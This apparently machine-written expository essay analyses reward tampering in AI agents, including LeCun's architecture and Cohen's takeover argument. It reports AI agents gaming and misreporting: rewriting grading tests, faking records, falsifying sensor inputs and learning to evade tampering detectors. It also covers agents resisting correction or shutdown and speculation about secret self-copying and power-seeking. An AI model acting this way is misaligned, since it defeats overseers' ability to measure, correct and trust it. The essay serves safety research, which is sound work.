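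The basic test looks for a path of arrows that starts at one of the agent's decisions, passes through some variable and ends at a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no incentive to influence that variable as a means to reward. For a tidying robot whose cost depends on the picture, two of the paths are

action → toys on the floor → camera picture → cost

action → cover on the lens → camera picture → cost

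The designers want the robot to use the first path, but the second also exists, so the test cannot rule out tampering.

Suppose the designers instead compute the cost from a pressure mat under the carpet, and the robot uses the camera only to navigate. The cover on the lens can then affect the cost only by changing what the robot sees and therefore what it does next. A second rule from Everitt and colleagues applies here. If every path from a variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The robot might clean its lens, but it would gain nothing by covering it.

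The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. The test also requires a complete diagram. If the robot could lift a corner of the mat, the designers would need another arrow, and the mat would have the same problem as the camera.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to separate reward-function tampering from input tampering. They count interfering with the human feedback that updates a reward function as reward-function tampering. In one of their examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite navigation, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. A robot that exploits a badly written reward without disturbing the function or its inputs is gaming the reward rather than tampering with it.

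Their test case for reward-function tampering is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

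The first remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge every predicted future by the agent's current reward function. If that function rewards rocks but not diamonds, a plan to switch on the reward for diamonds earns nothing extra. The agent may still care what its future self will do, depending on which of two ways it is built.

One version plans for the fact that a changed reward function will change its later actions. This agent stays off the tiles, so it does not tamper to raise its score. But it resists correction by avoiding the user, because a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, and it goes on gathering them. The other version plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, even if somebody changes that function. It neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.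 However, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage, so designers have to choose between protection and openness to correction.

The results depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or agents can read it, because the agent might then change it to persuade them to cooperate.
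- The function scores only the state of the world and does not score which reward function the agent has.
- For the agent that plans around changes, the function also reveals nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

Another group of remedies lets the agent plan for corrections without steering them. The agent can treat the user's feedback as evidence about a reward function that it cannot change. Or it can optimise the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless default policy. In both cases the agent still has a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it. With the first approach, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative if it is wrong about how feedback relates to what the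 user wants.

### Rewards on histories and beliefs

These methods do not stop input tampering, because even an unchanged reward function computes the wrong reward if its input is false. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can cover parts of its view with fake diamonds. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

One solution is to give the reward function the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can withhold the reward when the agent has fetched the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, because the function could reward only that behaviour. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But a designer who can specify the behaviour this precisely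 could program it directly. A useful function would have to identify success however the agent achieved it, and their proof does not provide a way to find one.

The other solution builds on Hibbard's idea. It computes reward from the agent's *belief state*, the summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to predict future observations. An agent that attached the fake diamonds itself can still represent where the real ones are. The solution works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly, the belief state represents progress on the task, and the agent has no incentive to change the predictive model that produces its beliefs. The second condition requires observations that sometimes reveal that progress.

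The last condition again raises the choice of whether the agent should account for changes to its model. An agent that considers how a new model would change its later actions may want to preserve the present one. An agent that plans as if the present model would stay in use has no reason to influence that model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. If the designers change the model, a fixed reward function can score the new beliefs incorrectly, just as a frozen cost can give wrong values when the representation changes.

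Everitt and colleagues find that their methods can be combined so that, under these assumptions, neither kind of tampering is a way to get more reward. They leave turning the principles into practical algorithms to later work, and their methods do not help designers choose a good reward function. But removing the incentive to tamper would be safer than relying on locks or encryption, which the researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around.

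### Four routes in LeCun's architecture

LeCun's design gives the agent at least four ways to reach a low cost without improving the world. His description of the modules does not work through them, so these answers are inferences from how he connects the modules:

| Route | Does planning reward it? | Does training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the sensors | Yes, if the predicted state follows the picture and not the world | Yes, if the critic learns from low costs recorded while the sensors were wrong |
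| Sending cost gradients into perception | No | Yes, if the gradients change the perception module's weights |
| Changing the configurator's weights | No, if the present weights score the whole plan | Yes, if the configurator learns by lowering the weighted total |
| Changing the cost code | No, if the present code scores the whole plan | Only if someone has already changed the code and the critic learns from its output |

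LeCun's cost module reads a state that the perception module has estimated or the world model has predicted. This resembles Hibbard's remedy, but its effect depends on what the state represents. In LeCun's notation, the perception module computes s = Enc(x), where x is the sensor input. The world model can learn by predicting the next state, with the perception module's later output as the correct answer. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, the perception module outputs a state representing a clean floor, and the world model learns to predict that state. When the encoding depends only on the latest picture, p in the camera example is therefore effectively 1. A more accurate world model then makes the problem worse, because it predicts more reliably that the photograph will lower the cost.

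The robot arm that Meta's researchers steered with goal photographs has a cost of this kind. If its world model had been trained on enough examples of pictures in front of a camera, it could predict that holding the goal photograph up to the camera would bring the cost close to zero.

LeCun's full design could lower p, because the world model can use the short-term memory to correct inconsistent information about the present. Designers could make use of this by training the robot on recordings in which something temporarily covers the lens. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about their grid, where the agent can later restore its true view. Training a model to predict what the agent will see once its view is restored favors keeping track of the real diamonds.

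Covering the camera can also make the robot worse at its other jobs, because its planner and cost module rely on the same perception. If losing its sight would raise the cost of those jobs by 5, covering the camera would cost 6 in total, even with a cost computed from the picture. Cleaning, at a cost of 4, would then be the better plan. But this deterrent disappears if the robot can hide only the messy corner of the room and still see everything else, or if the designers give the cost module its own camera.

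LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning doesn't change the perception module, because the planner uses the gradient to adjust only the actions. During learning, the gradient may also change the modules' weights. LeCun notes that the gradient cannot pass through the real world to the actions that caused the present state. So if the cost of the present state trains anything directly, it trains the perception module that estimated that state.

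Suppose there is one unit of mess, and perception reports w units, so that w = 1 is accurate and w = 0 means that the robot sees nothing. Training penalises the squared error in the report and also adds λ times the intrinsic cost, which is 10 per reported unit:

(1 − w)² + 10λw

For small λ, the minimum is at w = 1 − 5λ. With λ = 0 the robot sees all the mess, with λ = 0.1 it sees half, and at λ = 0.2 or above it sees none. The training procedure makes the robot blind to mess, even if the robot doesn't understand cameras or form a plan. If the same gradient changes the world model's weights, it can train the model to predict futures with lower costs than the ones that will happen.

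Designers can prevent this by using the cost to train only the actor, and training perception and the world model only on how well they predict. Perception would then have to learn which details matter for the task from something other than the cost.

The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, and the actor scores a plan with the weights in force when it plans, so lowering the weights later would not reduce the plan's predicted cost. But training that rewards the configurator for a low weighted total favours small weights on every drive that is hard to satisfy, including guardrails. For example, a tidying robot with weights of 1 on toys and 2 on battery shortfall had a cost of 5.2 in one state. If the configurator cut both weights to a tenth, the cost would fall to 0.52 with the same toys on the floor and the same charge in the battery. Scoring the configurator with a separate set of fixed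 weights would remove the incentive to shrink them.

LeCun's planner already follows Schmidhuber's principle, because it applies its present cost function to every predicted state. It therefore gains nothing by rewriting its cost code. If the robot rewrote its counter to return zero, the predicted states would still contain ten toys, and the present counter would still count ten. The planner also chooses a whole sequence of actions as if it would carry them all out, like the version in the grid that does not resist correction. Within its planning horizon, it has no reason to stop its owner from installing a new cost module, unless its world model predicts that the new module will change its behaviour. It can have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because a world model can easily predict that a robot without power will not pick up any toys.

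The critic weakens this protection, because it learns from the intrinsic costs stored in memory. Suppose someone set the counter to zero by mistake, and the robot recorded zero costs in a room full of toys. The critic would learn that a state with a broken counter leads to a cost of 0, while it still predicts 5 for "ten toys, basket in hand". After a repair, the robot could have a reason to break the counter again, even though its current cost function would count every toy. A covered lens can mislead the critic in the same way. Designers could reduce the risk by recomputing stored costs with the correct function before training the critic, and by discarding records made while a sensor was faulty.

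### An agent that learns its goal from rewards

LeCun's agent has a built-in intrinsic cost, whereas many reinforcement-learning agents receive rewards from outside and have to work out what produces them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent of this second kind would interfere with the process that delivers its reward.

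The argument is about the difference between a message and what it refers to. Suppose an owner types a number into a tablet every evening to rate her satisfaction with her robot's work. Two explanations of the robot's past rewards fit all the evidence so far. The reward may be her satisfaction, or it may be whatever number somebody enters into the tablet. If the robot enters a number itself, it receives that number as its reward, which fits the second explanation. No observation can refute that explanation.

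*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes why an agent would test the two explanations. Say the robot earns 5 a day for tidying and has 100 days left, so honest work will bring 500. By using the tablet itself it could enter 10 every day, which would be worth 1,000 if the number is what counts. If the owner's satisfaction is what counts, a one-day test earns nothing that day, and the robot goes back to tidying for a total of 495. If q is the probability that the number is what counts, the test is worth

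1,000q + 495(1 − q)

This is more than 500 once q is above about 1%, so the robot has a reason to try the tablet even if it is almost certain that its owner's satisfaction is what counts.

The example includes most of the assumptions the argument needs. The agent must think of both explanations and give the second a meaningful probability. It must also plan ahead, understand the value of an experiment, and stand to lose little by running it. If the owner would permanently switch off a robot that touched the tablet, the robot could lose up to 500 by testing, and the test would look much worse. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* discusses further assumptions in the paper. The agent needs a wide enough range of actions, which internet access might provide, and it must be able to beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

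In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen writes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Tampering could lead to this because an agent that controls its reward would still have an incentive to make that control more secure, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. How far it would go depends on how much it values a little extra security and on what people can do to stop it, so this step is less certain than the argument for tampering itself.

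The 2020 paper proposes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst result under any of the explanations the agent takes seriously. In the example, honest work earns 500 under both explanations, and the test earns only 495 in the worse case, so the agent does not touch the tablet. This works only if the agent is pessimistic enough to take the intended explanation seriously. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion and several other approaches, such as imitating people or planning only for the near future, and have concerns about all of them.

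In LeCun's agent, the ambiguity is instead in the inputs to the intrinsic cost. The agent doesn't have to guess the cost function, which is part of its code, but the function's inputs are learned numbers. A number that tracked toys during training could represent toys or pictures of toys. A scorer for human joy has the same ambiguity, because every example of joy it learned from was also a video of someone looking joyful.

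### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner, who led the mathematical work on power-seeking, argued that trained agents generally do not optimise reward, which contradicts a premise of many such arguments. He focused on methods that train a policy directly, without a world model. In these methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if thoughts about it never led to reward, training has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button. A robot that aims to clear rubbish would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons.

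In his follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner recalls suggesting the term "cognition-updater" in place of "reward" because he thought some people assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. He also separates seeking reward for its own sake from finding unintended solutions to a task, which language models often do. An agent that cheats to pass a test may not care about the reward signal, and Turner notes that models have rarely altered their own reward function in experiments.

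Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He thought then that an agent would not know about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

The two arguments mostly apply to different agents. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that has a theory of what produces its reward and plans to get more of it. Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, would maximise reward, but argues that training a policy does not generally produce such an agent. The phrase "the agent's target" can hide this difference, because a training procedure can select for high reward while the policy it produces pursues something else.

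LeCun's design contains both kinds of system. In its planning mode, the agent is built to choose actions that minimize its predicted cost, so Turner's reply does not rule out tampering if a photograph over the lens would lower that cost. The faster mode uses a policy trained to imitate the planner. This policy may copy a habit of covering the camera if the planner had one, but it will not search for new ways to tamper.

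The critic is an intermediate case because planning uses its estimates as part of the target, but past costs have shaped those estimates. A critic that has never encountered a covered lens has not learned to favour one, which supports Turner's view. It could still give the tape a good score if the perception module encodes a photograph of a clean floor and a real clean floor as the same numbers, because the critic then has to rate them equally.

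## What experiments show about tampering

To test whether training produces agents that tamper, researchers can give an agent the means to disturb its own reward or measurements. Agents in these experiments often score well without doing the task, mostly by gaming or interfering with a grader. The main worry about LeCun's design is that an agent might falsify its own perceptions, which few of these agents do.

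### Early test environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small grid worlds in which the agent receives a visible reward and the researchers keep a hidden score for what they really want. In one grid, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent, while the hidden score counts the plants that really are watered. If the agent enters a cell with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered to it, though the real plants keep drying out.

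The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning agents on the grid for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants. The fixed reward function did not prevent this input tampering.

However, neither agent planned with a world model. Each found the bucket by trial and error and learned to return to it. Leike and colleagues also discuss whether the test is unfair, since the agent cannot know that the bucket isn't a very effective sprinkler.

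In most simulators, the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection with a 3D simulator that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) measured how often agents tampered in a task of collecting apples. An episode counted as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true value by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent trained on a secure reward signal earned 14.8. It had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so accidents can explain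 a rate of about 6%.

Kumar and colleagues treat moving the blocks as equivalent to changing the reward function, because the agent receives the same false rewards either way. This is true of an agent that learns from rewards it receives, but LeCun's planner applies a cost function in its own code to predicted states, so it has no blocks to move. The bucket is a more relevant warning for this planner, because it relies on a camera whose view could be altered.

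### Language models and their graders

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grids to four language models as text, without training them on the task. On the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar gap, while one of the two Qwen models scored 5.01 on both measures.

The gaps are weak evidence of input tampering. GPT-5-mini did not simply stay under the bucket, since its visible reward fell short of the possible 55 or so. The prompts also left out the objective, and it is hard to call a model's behaviour cheating if the model doesn't know it should water tomatoes. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether stating the objective matters on another grid, a boat race in which an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. Telling a Qwen model to complete laps raised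 its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that a second Qwen model reached without being told. When they trained smaller models on the boat race and three other grids, optimising the visible reward widened the gap.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an early study of reward-function tampering in language models, found that models that had learned simple kinds of gaming went on to tamper directly with their reward. Standard countermeasures did not eliminate the behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), note that the rates were low and that nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible". This rating, which is based on two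 studies, grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in its production training led to misalignment beyond the hacked tasks. An immutable cost would not rule out a similar effect in LeCun's agent, because its critic and fast policy still learn.

Later work has made reward-function tampering easy to produce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model that learns to write code and has permission to change the tests that grade it. The model rewrites the tests so that they pass any answer. The researchers chose this set-up to make the behaviour easy to study, and they don't claim that production systems work this way. They note that denying access to the tests is generally simpler than the remedy they studied.

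It is harder to deny a model access to its reward when the model grades its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that developers increasingly use a model's judgement of its own answers in training, which could give the model control over its reward. This tampering may also be hard to detect, because a model could learn subtle ways of writing that raise its grades without improving its answers.

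Some cases arose without a special set-up. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases of reward hacking, found in a light check of a 9-billion-parameter model that had learned through reinforcement learning to work at a computer's command line. In one, the model had to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it read the key from the program's internal data. In its reasoning, the model called this cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand.

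The second case resembles taping a photograph over a camera, except that the false picture was for the grader. The model stated in its reasoning that the real files were gone. If its objective had been a fixed cost computed from its own beliefs about the documents, the placeholders would not have lowered that cost. They would lower it if the cost included LeCun's drive for praise, because an owner who sees the expected files may praise the agent for work it hasn't done.

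Cheating of this kind can make it hard to say how capable a system is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, for example by obtaining information about hidden tests or expected answers. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

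| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Most of the behaviour it describes is reward hacking. A model that finds the expected answer has exploited the test, but the test still correctly checks whether the model's answer matches.

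The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved more direct interference. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

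The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check the records of their work to see whether they had solved the tasks as intended. OpenAI had apparently never implemented this check, but the agents looked for ways to defeat it by changing the target software, the records or the grading. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

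The ExploitGym agents formed theories about what produced their score and ran experiments to test them. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the other agents. This fits part of the argument by Cohen and colleagues about agents that learn their goal from rewards. Like the robot with the tablet, an agent with an impossible task had little to lose by experimenting.

The incident doesn't settle Turner's question of whether agents seek reward for its own sake, because an agent might think its task is to get a passing score. METR's evidence is also limited. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records to review that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

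An agent with a built-in cost has no outside scorer to investigate unless its designers include one in the task. People would still test such an agent before using it, and LeCun proposes correcting objectives by trial and error in sandboxes. If the agent's cost depended on passing those tests, the agent would have the same reason as the ExploitGym agents to study how the tests work.

### Plans that exploit the world model

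Experiments on planners with learned world models come closer to LeCun's architecture. These planners can choose a plan that scores well in the world model but not in reality, even without deceiving a grader or tampering with their sensors.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that, like Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, try to reach the state shown in a goal image. Their standard planner uses the same kind of sampling search, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran its plan in the simulator. They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts it will succeed but it fails when executed.

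On a task of getting through a door in a wall, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. On two other tasks, this share was 16% and 7%. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, it was between 14% and 68% for seven and at most 8% for the other six.

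Liu and colleagues found a similar divergence in a planner that follows the gradient of the cost. The new results show that sampling-based planners can have this problem too, although earlier work had described the standard sampling-based planner as comparatively robust to model errors.

The world model's own output did not reveal the failures. Its predicted cost barely separated bad plans from good ones, scoring 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on a cube-moving task, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Checking whether the predicted final state resembled the training data did no better, because the model predicted realistic endings for plans that would fail. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced losses on the wall task from 52% to 37% but lowered success on the other two tasks.

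The remedy that worked was a *round-trip check*. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates which movement would lead from one to the other. The planner then minimises

ĉ + λr

where ĉ is the predicted cost, r is the mismatch between the estimated and the planned movement, and λ sets the weight of the mismatch. Suppose a plan contains five pushes that add up to 10 centimetres, but the predicted states look like states 3 centimetres apart. The mismatch counts against the plan even if the predicted ending is perfect. The check compares only the total of the five pushes because many different sequences connect the same two states.

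This check raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer on the models tested. When the planner could look again and replan, the check raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%. Part of the problem on the wall task was that some recorded positions in the training data didn't match the pictures. A world model retrained on corrected positions reached 82%.

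These failures also apply to an agent with a fixed intrinsic cost, since the cost function was fixed in every test and the planner exploited the model's predictions instead. But a robot with a bad plan can correct course when its next picture shows the real result. Input tampering lasts longer, because a robot that has taped a photograph over its lens sees just what it predicted. The round-trip check would probably not catch that plan, because the movements needed to apply the tape would match the predicted states.

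None of the planners that Tian and colleagues tested could cover its camera, so the results don't show whether a planner with a learned world model would block its own sensor when doing so lowered its cost. To test this directly, researchers could train the world model on recordings in which objects sometimes block the lens, put a goal photograph within the robot's reach, and see whether the planner has the robot hold the photograph up to the camera.

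### Remedies tested on agents that could tamper

The apple-collecting task in REALab was also used to compare remedies for tampering. One was to train a network to detect tampering and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it found any. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But a new agent that trained against the detector learned to get around it. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the response that ended the episode.

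Another remedy changed the feedback the agent learns from. In *approval* training, a supervisor rates how good each action is overall, and the agent maximises the rating for its present action without planning for later ones. Such an agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it still moves them if they are close by. *Decoupled approval* removes this incentive as well by having the agent pick two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carry out one and ask for a rating of the other.

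Suppose the agent is equally likely to pick up an apple, which deserves a rating of 2, or to throw a block, which deserves 0 but adds 50 to whatever rating the agent reads next. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, the apple gets 2 and throwing the block gets 50. If it picks the action to ask about independently of the action it carries out, the extra 50 arrives half the time whichever action it asked about. The apple averages 2 + 25 = 27 and throwing the block averages 0 + 25 = 25, so training favours the apple.

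The results, with the better of two learning methods for each kind of approval, were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With the other learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

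Decoupled approval thus reduced tampering to the accidental rate without anyone needing to recognise the tampering. The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every action's rating by the same amount. It fails for an action that specifically raises its own rating, such as persuading the owner that rearranging the furniture was a good idea. The ratings in the experiment came from a network trained with access to the true reward, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Researchers have also tried approval training on an agent that could block a camera.

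Detectors may be more useful if developers keep them out of training and use them only to decide whether to release an agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* suggests this, but warns that an agent may tamper visibly early in training and later learn to do it undetected. METR has a similar concern about language models. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

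A detector that works on a fixed set of examples may therefore fail once an agent adapts to it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends that researchers build better benchmarks and also train agents in order to measure success more directly.

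## Rewards modelled on human social drives

An agent that trains against a tampering detector can learn to evade the detector and go on tampering. Steven Byrnes, who criticised the drives LeCun proposed, thinks almost every reward in use today encourages this. He is looking for a reward that would not, starting from the inborn drives that lead people to care about each other and about their own conduct. The reward is meant for hypothetical future systems he calls *brain-like AGI*, which would match human abilities by learning and planning the way he thinks the brain does. Like LeCun's agent, they would have a world model, a critic and a function written by the designers.

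### Learning not to get caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Examples are a game score and a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Under such a reward, an agent loses reward for lying only when somebody notices, so the reward does not distinguish "do not lie" from "do not get caught lying". Byrnes argues that the agent will end up with the second motive.

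Suppose a household robot sometimes breaks a vase. Admitting it costs 5. Lying costs nothing if the owner believes the robot and 20 if she finds out. On half of these occasions she finds out 80% of the time, and on the other half only 5% of the time. The average costs are

| What the robot does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always admits it | 5 |
| Always lies | ½ × 16 + ½ × 1 = 8.5 |
| Lies only when discovery is unlikely | ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 |

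Training therefore favours the robot that has learned which lies are safe. A heavier penalty can change this, but it has to be above 100 if the owner discovers only 5% of the safe lies, and no penalty is heavy enough if nobody discovers them.

Byrnes recommends traps, in which a lie looks safe but isn't, for checking an agent, but not as the main way to give it good motives. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been caught and harshly punished each time. The punishments taught the prisoner which escapes fail, but he wants to be free as much as before, so he will walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Byrnes also doubts that training would settle on "never lie" just because that rule is simpler, since game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when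 they turn blue.

One commenter objected that monitors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In the vase example, training would never favour lying if every lie had more than a 25% chance of discovery. But the robot would then never have met a safe lie, so training would not separate "never lie" from "lie when it is safe", and the robot's motive would depend on how it generalised. Byrnes concedes that good monitors might keep an agent from drifting far. He still expects some violations to slip through and teach the agent that undetected violations bring reward, and his claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure of not being caught.

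The apple-collecting agent that learned to get around its tampering detector is small-scale evidence for the mechanism, though it learned only to collect false readings. Byrnes thinks a capable agent would go much further and want to copy itself secretly onto the internet and gather money and power there, because a copy outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal.

The same commenter pointed out that developers usually reward an agent for what it achieves within a limited period, so training reinforces only the deceptions that bring reward within that period. The commenter thought the argument supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes replied that an agent with foresight can want things far beyond its training period, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. He toned down some of his supporting arguments after the exchange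 but kept the conclusion.

The commenter's wording seems closer to what the argument establishes. The costs in the vase example show which behaviour scores best, and Byrnes notes that reinforcement learning often fails to find that behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that agents similar to those that want reward are about as plausible or more so, and pose different risks. Byrnes applies his argument to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning. He attributes most of current models' abilities to their earlier training on text.

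### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes instead proposes a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards already do this, since whether something is new depends on what the agent knows, but Byrnes believes that curiosity makes an agent harder to control. He thinks a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent trained by reinforcement learning. His main example of such a reward working is the human brain.

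*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out the hypothesis behind these rewards. It divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the inborn drives. The Steering Subsystem has roughly the same role as LeCun's intrinsic cost.

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the Steering Subsystem produces many of the social drives. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides its output into four rewards, according to whether a person regards somebody as a friend or an enemy and whether that somebody is thinking about them:

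| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

*Sympathy Reward* is positive when a person's friend, or someone they admire, seems to feel pleasure, and negative when that friend or admired person seems to suffer. *Approval Reward* responds to the same feelings when they are directed at the person, such as a friend's pleasure with a present from them. It leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the customs of those they admire. The two rewards for enemies make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights, and Byrnes would leave both out of an artificial agent. He worries slightly that this could damage sympathy, because an agent with no capacity for spite may be worse at simulating how people feel.

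### How a thought can trigger a reward

These rewards respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. A friend's illness is upsetting even when the friend is in another country. Byrnes uses the example of a big spider to explain how that is possible.

Genes can build a detector that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that responds to the belief that a spider is hidden nearby, because that belief is a pattern in the brain built from concepts learned after birth. If only the detector triggers the punishment, people will learn to avoid it by closing their eyes.

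In a simple example, seeing a spider brings a reward of −10, and the critic at first also predicts −10 for a spider that is nearby but hidden. The hidden spider brings a reward of 0. If each experience moves the critic's prediction halfway to the actual reward, the prediction goes from −10 to −5, then to −2.5 and −1.25. After a few such experiences, the person no longer minds hidden spiders.

Byrnes's solution puts a second learned predictor before the reward, an arrangement he calls generalisation upstream of the reward. This predictor learns which thoughts occur when the inborn detector responds to a spider. Similar thoughts later activate the predictor, which triggers the punishment. If its confidence that there is a hidden spider is 80% and the punishment is proportional to that confidence, the reward is −8, and the critic's prediction settles at −8 instead of fading to zero.

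The predictor must not learn that there is no spider just because the eyes are closed, or it would unlearn the connection as well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this problem in detecting people by updating a learned person-detector only when inborn detectors pick up a face, voice or touch. At other times, the learned detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people.

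Punishing an agent based on its beliefs would offer some protection against input tampering. If a robot tapes a photograph over its lens to hide a crying child, it still believes the child is crying, and that belief is enough to trigger the punishment. As with a cost computed from a modelled world, this works only if the agent's model retains what the photograph hides.

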